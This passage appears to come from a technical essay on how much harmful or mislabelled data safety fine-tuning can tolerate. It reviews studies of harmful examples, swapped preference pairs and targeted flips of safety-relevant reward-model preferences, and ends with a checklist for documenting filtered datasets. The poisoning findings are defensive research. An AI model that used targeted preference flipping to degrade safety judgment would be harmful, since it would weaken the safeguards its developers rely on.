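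Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment with 6,000 examples, three seeds and between 10% and 90% correct data in coding, finance, health and law. Their design is good, but they contradict themselves about the most relevant result. They call the effects of 10–25% incorrect data insignificant in one place and report a tenfold rise in dangerous outputs in another, so the experiment is weak evidence for any threshold.

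*Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports an older experiment, closer to safety training, that used 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, with 10% to 30% of them harmful. Even at 10%, the lowest share tested, the trained model gave notably more harmful responses.

*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested preference training on a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in 10%, 20% and 40% of pairs. Models trained with ordinary direct preference optimization got markedly worse as the share of swapped pairs grew, while a method that also used an outside reward model was the most robust to the swaps.

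Even the version with no swapped pairs probably wasn't clean, since Kumar and colleagues' judge found many of the dataset's preferred responses unsafe. That would explain why, in Yang, Tao and colleagues' experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on the data raised Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate from 32.2% to 70.6%, while direct preference optimization lowered it to 20.6%. Learning which of two responses is safer can help a model even if both are bad, but imitating the safer one teaches it to write bad responses. The tolerable share of bad examples therefore depends on the training method, and datasets of single responses to imitate probably need to be the cleanest.

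The damage also depends on which examples are bad. *SAFER* (2025) reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the preferences used to train small reward models, choosing pairs especially relevant to safety. The reward models became substantially worse at judging safety but kept their ability to judge ordinary conversation. The bad examples that a filter accepts are concentrated where its scorer is weakest, so an experiment that adds bad examples at random may underestimate the damage.

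Removing every example that a filter flags doesn't guarantee a safe model. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports on image generators trained with different shares of unsafe images. A model trained only on images that a safety classifier had passed, 769,000 in total, still produced unsafe images 15.3% of the time. Using a safer component to read the prompt reduced this to 9.6%, so part of the problem came from outside the filtered data.

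A direct test of how leaks in safety examples affect a model would be fairly simple. The developer would hold the prompts and the number of examples fixed, replace 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% of the good responses with real leaks from the generator, and train several models at each level. They would need to test the models on the categories that contained the leaks and on others. Until someone runs this experiment, a developer can't derive an acceptable leak rate from published results and has to measure the effect of leaks on their own model.

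### What a dataset's documentation should state

Other people can judge a filtered dataset only if they know how its developer filtered it. The documentation should state:

- the scorer's exact name and version, its settings, and whether it is related to the generator
- the full rules or prompt it received, including the type of response expected for each kind of request
- the cut-off for each group of examples, how the developer chose it, and how the filter combined several judges or handled missing verdicts
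- the number of candidates and the acceptance rate for each harm category, response type and generator
- the prompts that lost every response, those left with only refusals, and any that the developer recovered by retrying or borrowing
- the audit's sample sizes, rater agreement, and error rates for kept and rejected examples, with upper limits where the raters found no errors
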